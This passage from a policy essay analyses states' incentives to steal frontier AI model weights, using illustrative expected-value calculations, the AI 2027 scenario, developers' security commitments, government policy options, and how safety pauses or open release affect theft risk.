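A state that expects to get more than one attempt has less reason to wait. Suppose the chance of success is 50 per cent now and 20 per cent later, and the later prize is three times as large. Waiting is worth 0.6 times the present prize. Trying now is worth 0.5 times the present prize, plus the value of a second attempt. Even if the first attempt cut the second's chance of success from 20 to 5 per cent, trying both times would be worth 0.5 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.65, slightly more than waiting.

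This comparison leaves out the cost and exposure risk of the extra attempt, and the fact that a thief with one research model already gains less from the next. If a successful first theft cut the value of the second model from three times that of the first to twice, trying both times would be worth about 0.63, still slightly more than waiting. A modest cost for the extra attempt would then make waiting the better choice.

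How quickly a developer recovers from a theft therefore matters. Dean's ten workshop participants saw only a 33 per cent chance that the US government would urgently help raise security to the highest level within six months of discovering that China had stolen a very capable hacking model. Dean assumed it would take twelve months. A thief might have a reasonable chance of stealing again in that time, although defences could improve a good deal before reaching the highest level.

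In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind by August 2027, and its AI speeds up research tenfold while OpenBrain's speeds it up 25-fold. Doves in the Chinese leadership want to try harder to steal the weights again, while hawks want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China would also like an arms control treaty, but American diplomats aren't interested. China doesn't steal again in this scenario, but theft is the moderate option for leaders who can't accept losing the race and don't want to risk a war.

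A writer of the scenario and a reviewer of a draft have disagreed about whether a second theft would have been worthwhile. The writer called the question a toss-up. The scenario includes only one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another much harder and slower, and because China was only two or three months behind and so had little to gain. The reviewer later guessed that China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, having become less confident in the defences that the scenario relied on, but still thought a single theft was plausible.

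Even a two-month lag can represent a lot of progress when research is very fast, so it is a weaker reason not to steal again than it seems. If stealing OpenBrain's model raised China's multiplier from 10 to 25 for two months, China would gain (25 − 10) × 2 = 30 months of ordinary progress, more than the 12 months from stealing Agent-2. But in the scenario, China is slower mainly because it is short of compute, which a theft wouldn't fix. If a better model closed less than half of the gap in multipliers, the gain would be under 15 months. The second theft might then be worth about as much as the first, with a lower chance of success.

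A state may also have less to lose from a second exposure if the victim has already responded to the first theft with sanctions and cyberattacks. In the exposure condition, cutting the damage from $5 billion to $2 billion raises the highest chance of exposure a state would accept for a $3 billion prize from 16 to 40 per cent. But if better defences also reduce the chance of success from 30 to 10 per cent, the state would accept only a 10 per cent chance of exposure. It might then decide not to try, even if it wants the model more than before.

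### Secret theft and open theft

Secrecy is most valuable to a state that hopes to steal again. If the first theft in the example stayed secret and didn't affect the chance of a second, trying both times would be worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 times the present prize, compared with 0.65 if the developer found out and tightened its defences. A secret theft also avoids retaliation and gives the leader no reason to speed up its own research.

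Keeping the theft secret takes time and limits how the thief can use the model. For example, the thief couldn't sell access to it and would have to explain any sudden improvement in its own models. Research is easier to hide than a commercial service, because a closed project can use the stolen model without showing its answers to outsiders. A model that can do research is therefore better suited to secret theft than one stolen for its commercial value.

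But the better a model is at research, the more progress a state loses by delaying the theft. Suppose a covert operation takes three months longer than an open one, and the thief would get no help from its own models. The delay would set the thief back by 1.5 months of ordinary progress if the stolen model had a multiplier of 1.5, and by 6 months if the multiplier were 3. A state that valued secrecy as much as 4 months of progress would steal the weaker model covertly and the stronger one openly.

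In *AI 2027*, China steals the model quickly and accepts that OpenBrain will probably notice, which it does the same morning. Dean expected each side to hide its sabotage early on, because an undetected flaw could slow the other's research for weeks or months. Later, with tensions already high, both sides would care less about detection.

The absence of known thefts may therefore mean different things at different times. While models speed up research only modestly, a capable thief has good reason to stay hidden and save its access for later. If states came to believe that a few months could decide the race, more of them would accept being discovered, and attempts they had hidden or postponed could suddenly become visible.

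## Whether developers and governments raise their defences in step

A stronger motive leads to more thefts only if defences don't improve enough to offset it. On the invented odds used earlier, moving from moderate to very strong defences cuts a $10 million operation's chance of success from 10 to 1 per cent, and a $1 billion operation's from 40 to 5 per cent. A state that ignored the risk of exposure and chose the option with the highest expected gain would act as follows:

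| Value of the model to the state | Moderate defences | Very strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | No attempt | No attempt |
| $5 billion | $1 billion operation, 40% chance | $10 million operation, 1% chance |
| $30 billion | $1 billion operation, 40% chance | $1 billion operation, 5% chance |

If the model's value rose from $40 million to $5 billion and defences stayed moderate, the chance of a successful theft would rise from zero to 40 per cent. With very strong defences it would rise only to 1 per cent, because the operation would no longer be worth its cost. Defences therefore don't have to improve as fast as the model's value rises, but very strong ones have to be in place before the model becomes valuable.

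### Why developers gain from better security

According to Dean, developers had little reason to guard their weights closely in 2025, because DeepSeek had brought free models close to the frontier and American companies gained more from letting many employees work with the weights than from restricting access. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at the second of five security levels and thought Google might be at the third. By his definition, a developer reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating a two-month attempt to steal its weights by an attacker of the matching grade.

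He expected this to change in 2026, when the American lead would start to compound and so become worth protecting. He thought American developers would then move to the third level, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. In his forecast, developers improve their security as their weights become more valuable, but the leading developer moves to the fourth level only after China has stolen its model.

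### Why a company may still spend too little

If a foreign state steals a company's model weights and uses them in a secret research project, the company may lose few customers. Much of the harm falls on the company's country, which loses a strategic advantage, and on anyone the thief attacks with the model. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $500 million security upgrade would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The upgrade would prevent $2.2 billion in losses on average, but only $200 million of that would be the developer's, so the developer would lose money by buying it. The upgrade would pay for itself only if a theft would cost the developer more than $5 billion.

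This is roughly why Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit if governments followed the advice. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

Competition also discourages developers from raising their defences. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argue that developers may see security as something that slows them down, and may hold back if they think their competitors aren't accepting the same delay. Suppose two American companies do research at the same speed and one is two months ahead. If only the leader adopts security measures, and they slow its research by 10 per cent, its lead disappears in 20 months. If they slow it by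 30 per cent, the lead disappears in less than seven months. A rule that slowed both companies equally would leave the lead intact.

The rule would not help against a foreign competitor that ignored it. A model's research ability also makes slowdowns from security more damaging, because each lost day of research now contains more progress. At a multiplier of 3, a 10 per cent slowdown sets the leader back by 3.6 months of ordinary progress a year. In the earlier example, a large power gained 5.2 months from a stolen research model. If the leader cared only about its research lead over that power, security measures that slowed research by 10 per cent would be worth adopting only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by about 70 percentage points. For a 2 per cent slowdown, a cut of about 14 points would be enough. The comparison leaves out everything else a thief could do with the model, but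 it shows why the case for very tight security depends so much on how far that security slows research.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much isolated networks slow research, though Anthropic has been trying to measure its own slowdown. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company postponed a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built the prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the lost productivity. It had given less attention to physical security, but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

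### What the developers have promised

Anthropic ties its security plans directly to research ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated research that a model can cross in two ways. One is the doubling of overall progress that Anthropic said in November it might imminently reach. The other is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company then separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

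| | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in view | The world's best-resourced attackers, as a subject for research | Anyone, including teams with the backing of top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive |
| Main measures | Ambitious security research; central logs of AI development that AI searches for threats | Security roughly at SL4, plus strict internal controls |
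| Strength of the commitment | Goals that it expects to meet | No unilateral commitment |

The recommendation mentions top-tier states, but SL4 is only meant to stop their standard operations. *The Checklist*, a LessWrong post about what AI safety will require, had earlier proposed a similar limit, calling for defences against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter objected that this was not enough for a model that greatly speeds up research, given how attractive it would be to steal. The objection is strong, since research ability is what could make the theft a top-priority operation. Anthropic does say, however, that the defences should match the strongest plausible attackers, which could mean going beyond SL4.

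Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company originally promised stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model passed a certain level of ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also promised to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Since February 2026, the company has made no such general promise, though it can still choose to pause. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

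Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3, its standard for current models, in May 2025. ASL-3 had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described the change as minor, but in *AI 2027* China uses spies inside an AI company to steal its model.

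In a passage on its current security dated February 2026, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It doesn't claim to have reached SL4 or SL5. The assessment is Anthropic's own, and the company keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report if the published version leaves out important information. The company also commissions a yearly outside check, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

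A state could also have several months in which Anthropic's models are already valuable but its programme to protect them is unfinished. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate research, or dramatically accelerate it, as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its target for the broad programme to harden its systems against theft is 1 July 2027. In October it added physical security at its data centres to that programme.

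Other developers' promises are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks companies had published by 2025, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, differed in how they tested models, which abilities triggered more security, and what security measures they then required. Google tightened security after judging that a Gemini model was approaching its threshold for help with damaging cyberattacks, which is a different trigger from research ability. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time dismissed fears of catastrophe from AI altogether.

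Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in June that new AI capabilities don't require new kinds of security, and that developers should build on established practices such as access controls and constant monitoring. That may be right for most attackers, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's search for unconventional ways to keep out the best-resourced ones. However, Meserole was mainly discussing AI-enabled cyberattacks and distillation, and hardly mentioned theft of weights.

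### What governments could do

Governments have more reason than companies to consider the wider harm from model theft. In August 2026, IFP recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency write guidelines for protecting weights from states, aimed at security levels SL4 or SL5. It judged that companies could not currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing their weights, and that adversaries would probably prioritise stealing a model that could fully automate AI research. IFP described the guidelines as consistent with the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

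IFP also wants the government to build a secure cluster. Developers and chipmakers would donate the hardware, and agencies would use the cluster for sensitive work. In an emergency, a developer could move its weights there. IFP cites RAND's estimate that a proof of concept would cost $37 million to $50 million and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. The larger version would cost about a third as much as a single top-priority operation to steal the weights. But the cluster would be used to run models rather than train them, and a developer needs a great many chips for experiments to make use of a research model. Storing a copy of the weights in the cluster would do little to prevent theft if the developer kept another copy on its ordinary systems.

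Guidelines also don't oblige anyone to follow them. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and held 17 interviews. They compare four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Developers covered | Security they expect | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High, and possibly enough against states | Heavy |
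| Security as a condition of federal use | Those that want government business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to cooperate | Low | Light |

The choice between voluntary and mandatory security standards depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI is. If their main worry is that states will steal research-capable models, the case for mandatory standards is fairly strong. Voluntary schemes have to be undemanding enough to attract members, and a thief can get most of what it wants from a single poorly defended developer near the frontier. The heavy burden of mandatory standards is a real objection, especially if rules written for several companies slow all of them and foreign competitors face nothing similar.

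The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips makes a stolen model harder to use, but it doesn't make theft more difficult. Some of IFP's other proposals would increase the incentive to steal. IFP estimates that American developers lead China by about eight months, and that tighter controls on chips and distillation could in the best case extend this lead to more than two years. If a rival had to wait 24 months instead of eight for an equal model, and the research multipliers stayed the same, stealing one would gain the rival three times as much progress. A government that closes the other routes to frontier AI therefore needs to protect model weights at the same time.

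### When a developer slows down for safety

A developer with a comfortable lead might use some of it to make its models safer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest research, beyond which companies would have reasons to move staff and chips to safety work or to wider use of existing models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. None of these steps by itself makes weights harder to copy, though global cooperation might give rivals less reason to try.

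Theft could undo such a slowdown. Suppose the leader stops improving its models for a time, and its rival would need 12 months of unaided research to discover the methods behind the leader's best model. If the rival steals that model at the start, it has the model immediately and can also use it to work out the methods faster. The speeds below come from the earlier formula for research speed:

| Rival's position | Research speed, compared with no AI | Months until it could build a better model |
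|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1.0 | 12 |
| Stolen model, a tenth of the leader's compute for running AI | 1.34 | 9.0 |
| Stolen model, half of it | 2.24 | 5.4 |
| Stolen model, all of it | 3.0 | 4.0 |

If the theft stays secret, the leader may think it has a year for safety research when it has five months. The rival has also made no promise to slow down, so it may use the model for the research that the leader thought too dangerous. A theft in month six does less damage, but a rival with half the leader's compute for running AI would still draw level after 8.7 months instead of 12.

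The pause also gives thieves more time. A 3 per cent chance of theft each month adds up to 17 per cent over six months and 31 per cent over a year. Normally, the developer's next model would make the stolen one obsolete, but during a pause the best model in the world stays the same. A state that had been waiting for a better model to steal then has no reason to keep waiting, particularly if it expects the developer's security to improve. However, the state gains less from a theft as its own models get better.

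Racing ahead isn't necessarily safer, because a developer that keeps improving its models creates a more valuable target every few months and has less time to secure it. A developer's lead in models is a poor measure of how long it can safely wait, unless it can also keep those models from being copied.

### Protecting a slowdown

A pause is a good time to improve security, because the main objection to tight security is that it slows research, and that matters less when the developer has already chosen to slow down. IFP expects that a secure lead would let companies move compute from automated research to security as well as safety. But Dean estimates that reaching the highest level of security would take about 12 months. If the monthly chance of theft fell steadily from 3 per cent to almost nothing over that year, the chance of theft over the whole year would still be 18 per cent. The work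 should therefore start well before the pause. Safety researchers also need to study the model closely, so a developer can't protect it by cutting off all access.

An agreement between rival states could reduce their reason to steal each other's models. According to Anthropic's recommendations, developers under a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If both sides limited automated research, a stolen research model would have no permitted use. But a government that meant to cheat would gain more from stealing, because its rival would be limiting automated research.

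The agreement would therefore need inspectors who could detect secret research. A thief needs many chips to get much research out of a stolen model, which gives inspectors something to look for. If they had a 70 per cent chance of stopping a secret project before it achieved anything, the large power's expected gain from a theft would fall from 5.2 months of progress to about 1.6. IFP says that most of the promising verification tools are not yet working prototypes, and wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres much as they track nuclear material. As a precedent for research on verification, it cites Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Even if an agreement prevented all secret research, states would still have a reason to steal the model for hacking.

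A developer could also remove the reason to steal a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. Dean expected Chinese companies to spend little on security for as long as they published their models. Sharing a model only with selected countries would remove some of the motive for theft. An ally with a firm guarantee of access would have less reason to want a stolen copy as insurance, but supervised access would not satisfy a rival that wanted to use the model in secret for its own research.

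Full release would satisfy the rival, but the developer could never take the weights back. In the example above, a year's pause with unimproved security carries a 31 per cent chance that one rival gets the model, whereas release makes it certain that every rival does, along with criminals and anyone else who can run it. The benefits would also go mainly to those with the most chips, so countries wouldn't benefit equally. Release makes sense only if the developer thinks theft is almost inevitable, or thinks that leaving the model in one company's or one country's hands is more dangerous than letting everyone have it. A developer that paused because the model's research ability seemed dangerous would find either reason hard to accept, since release would let everyone else continue the research it had stopped.
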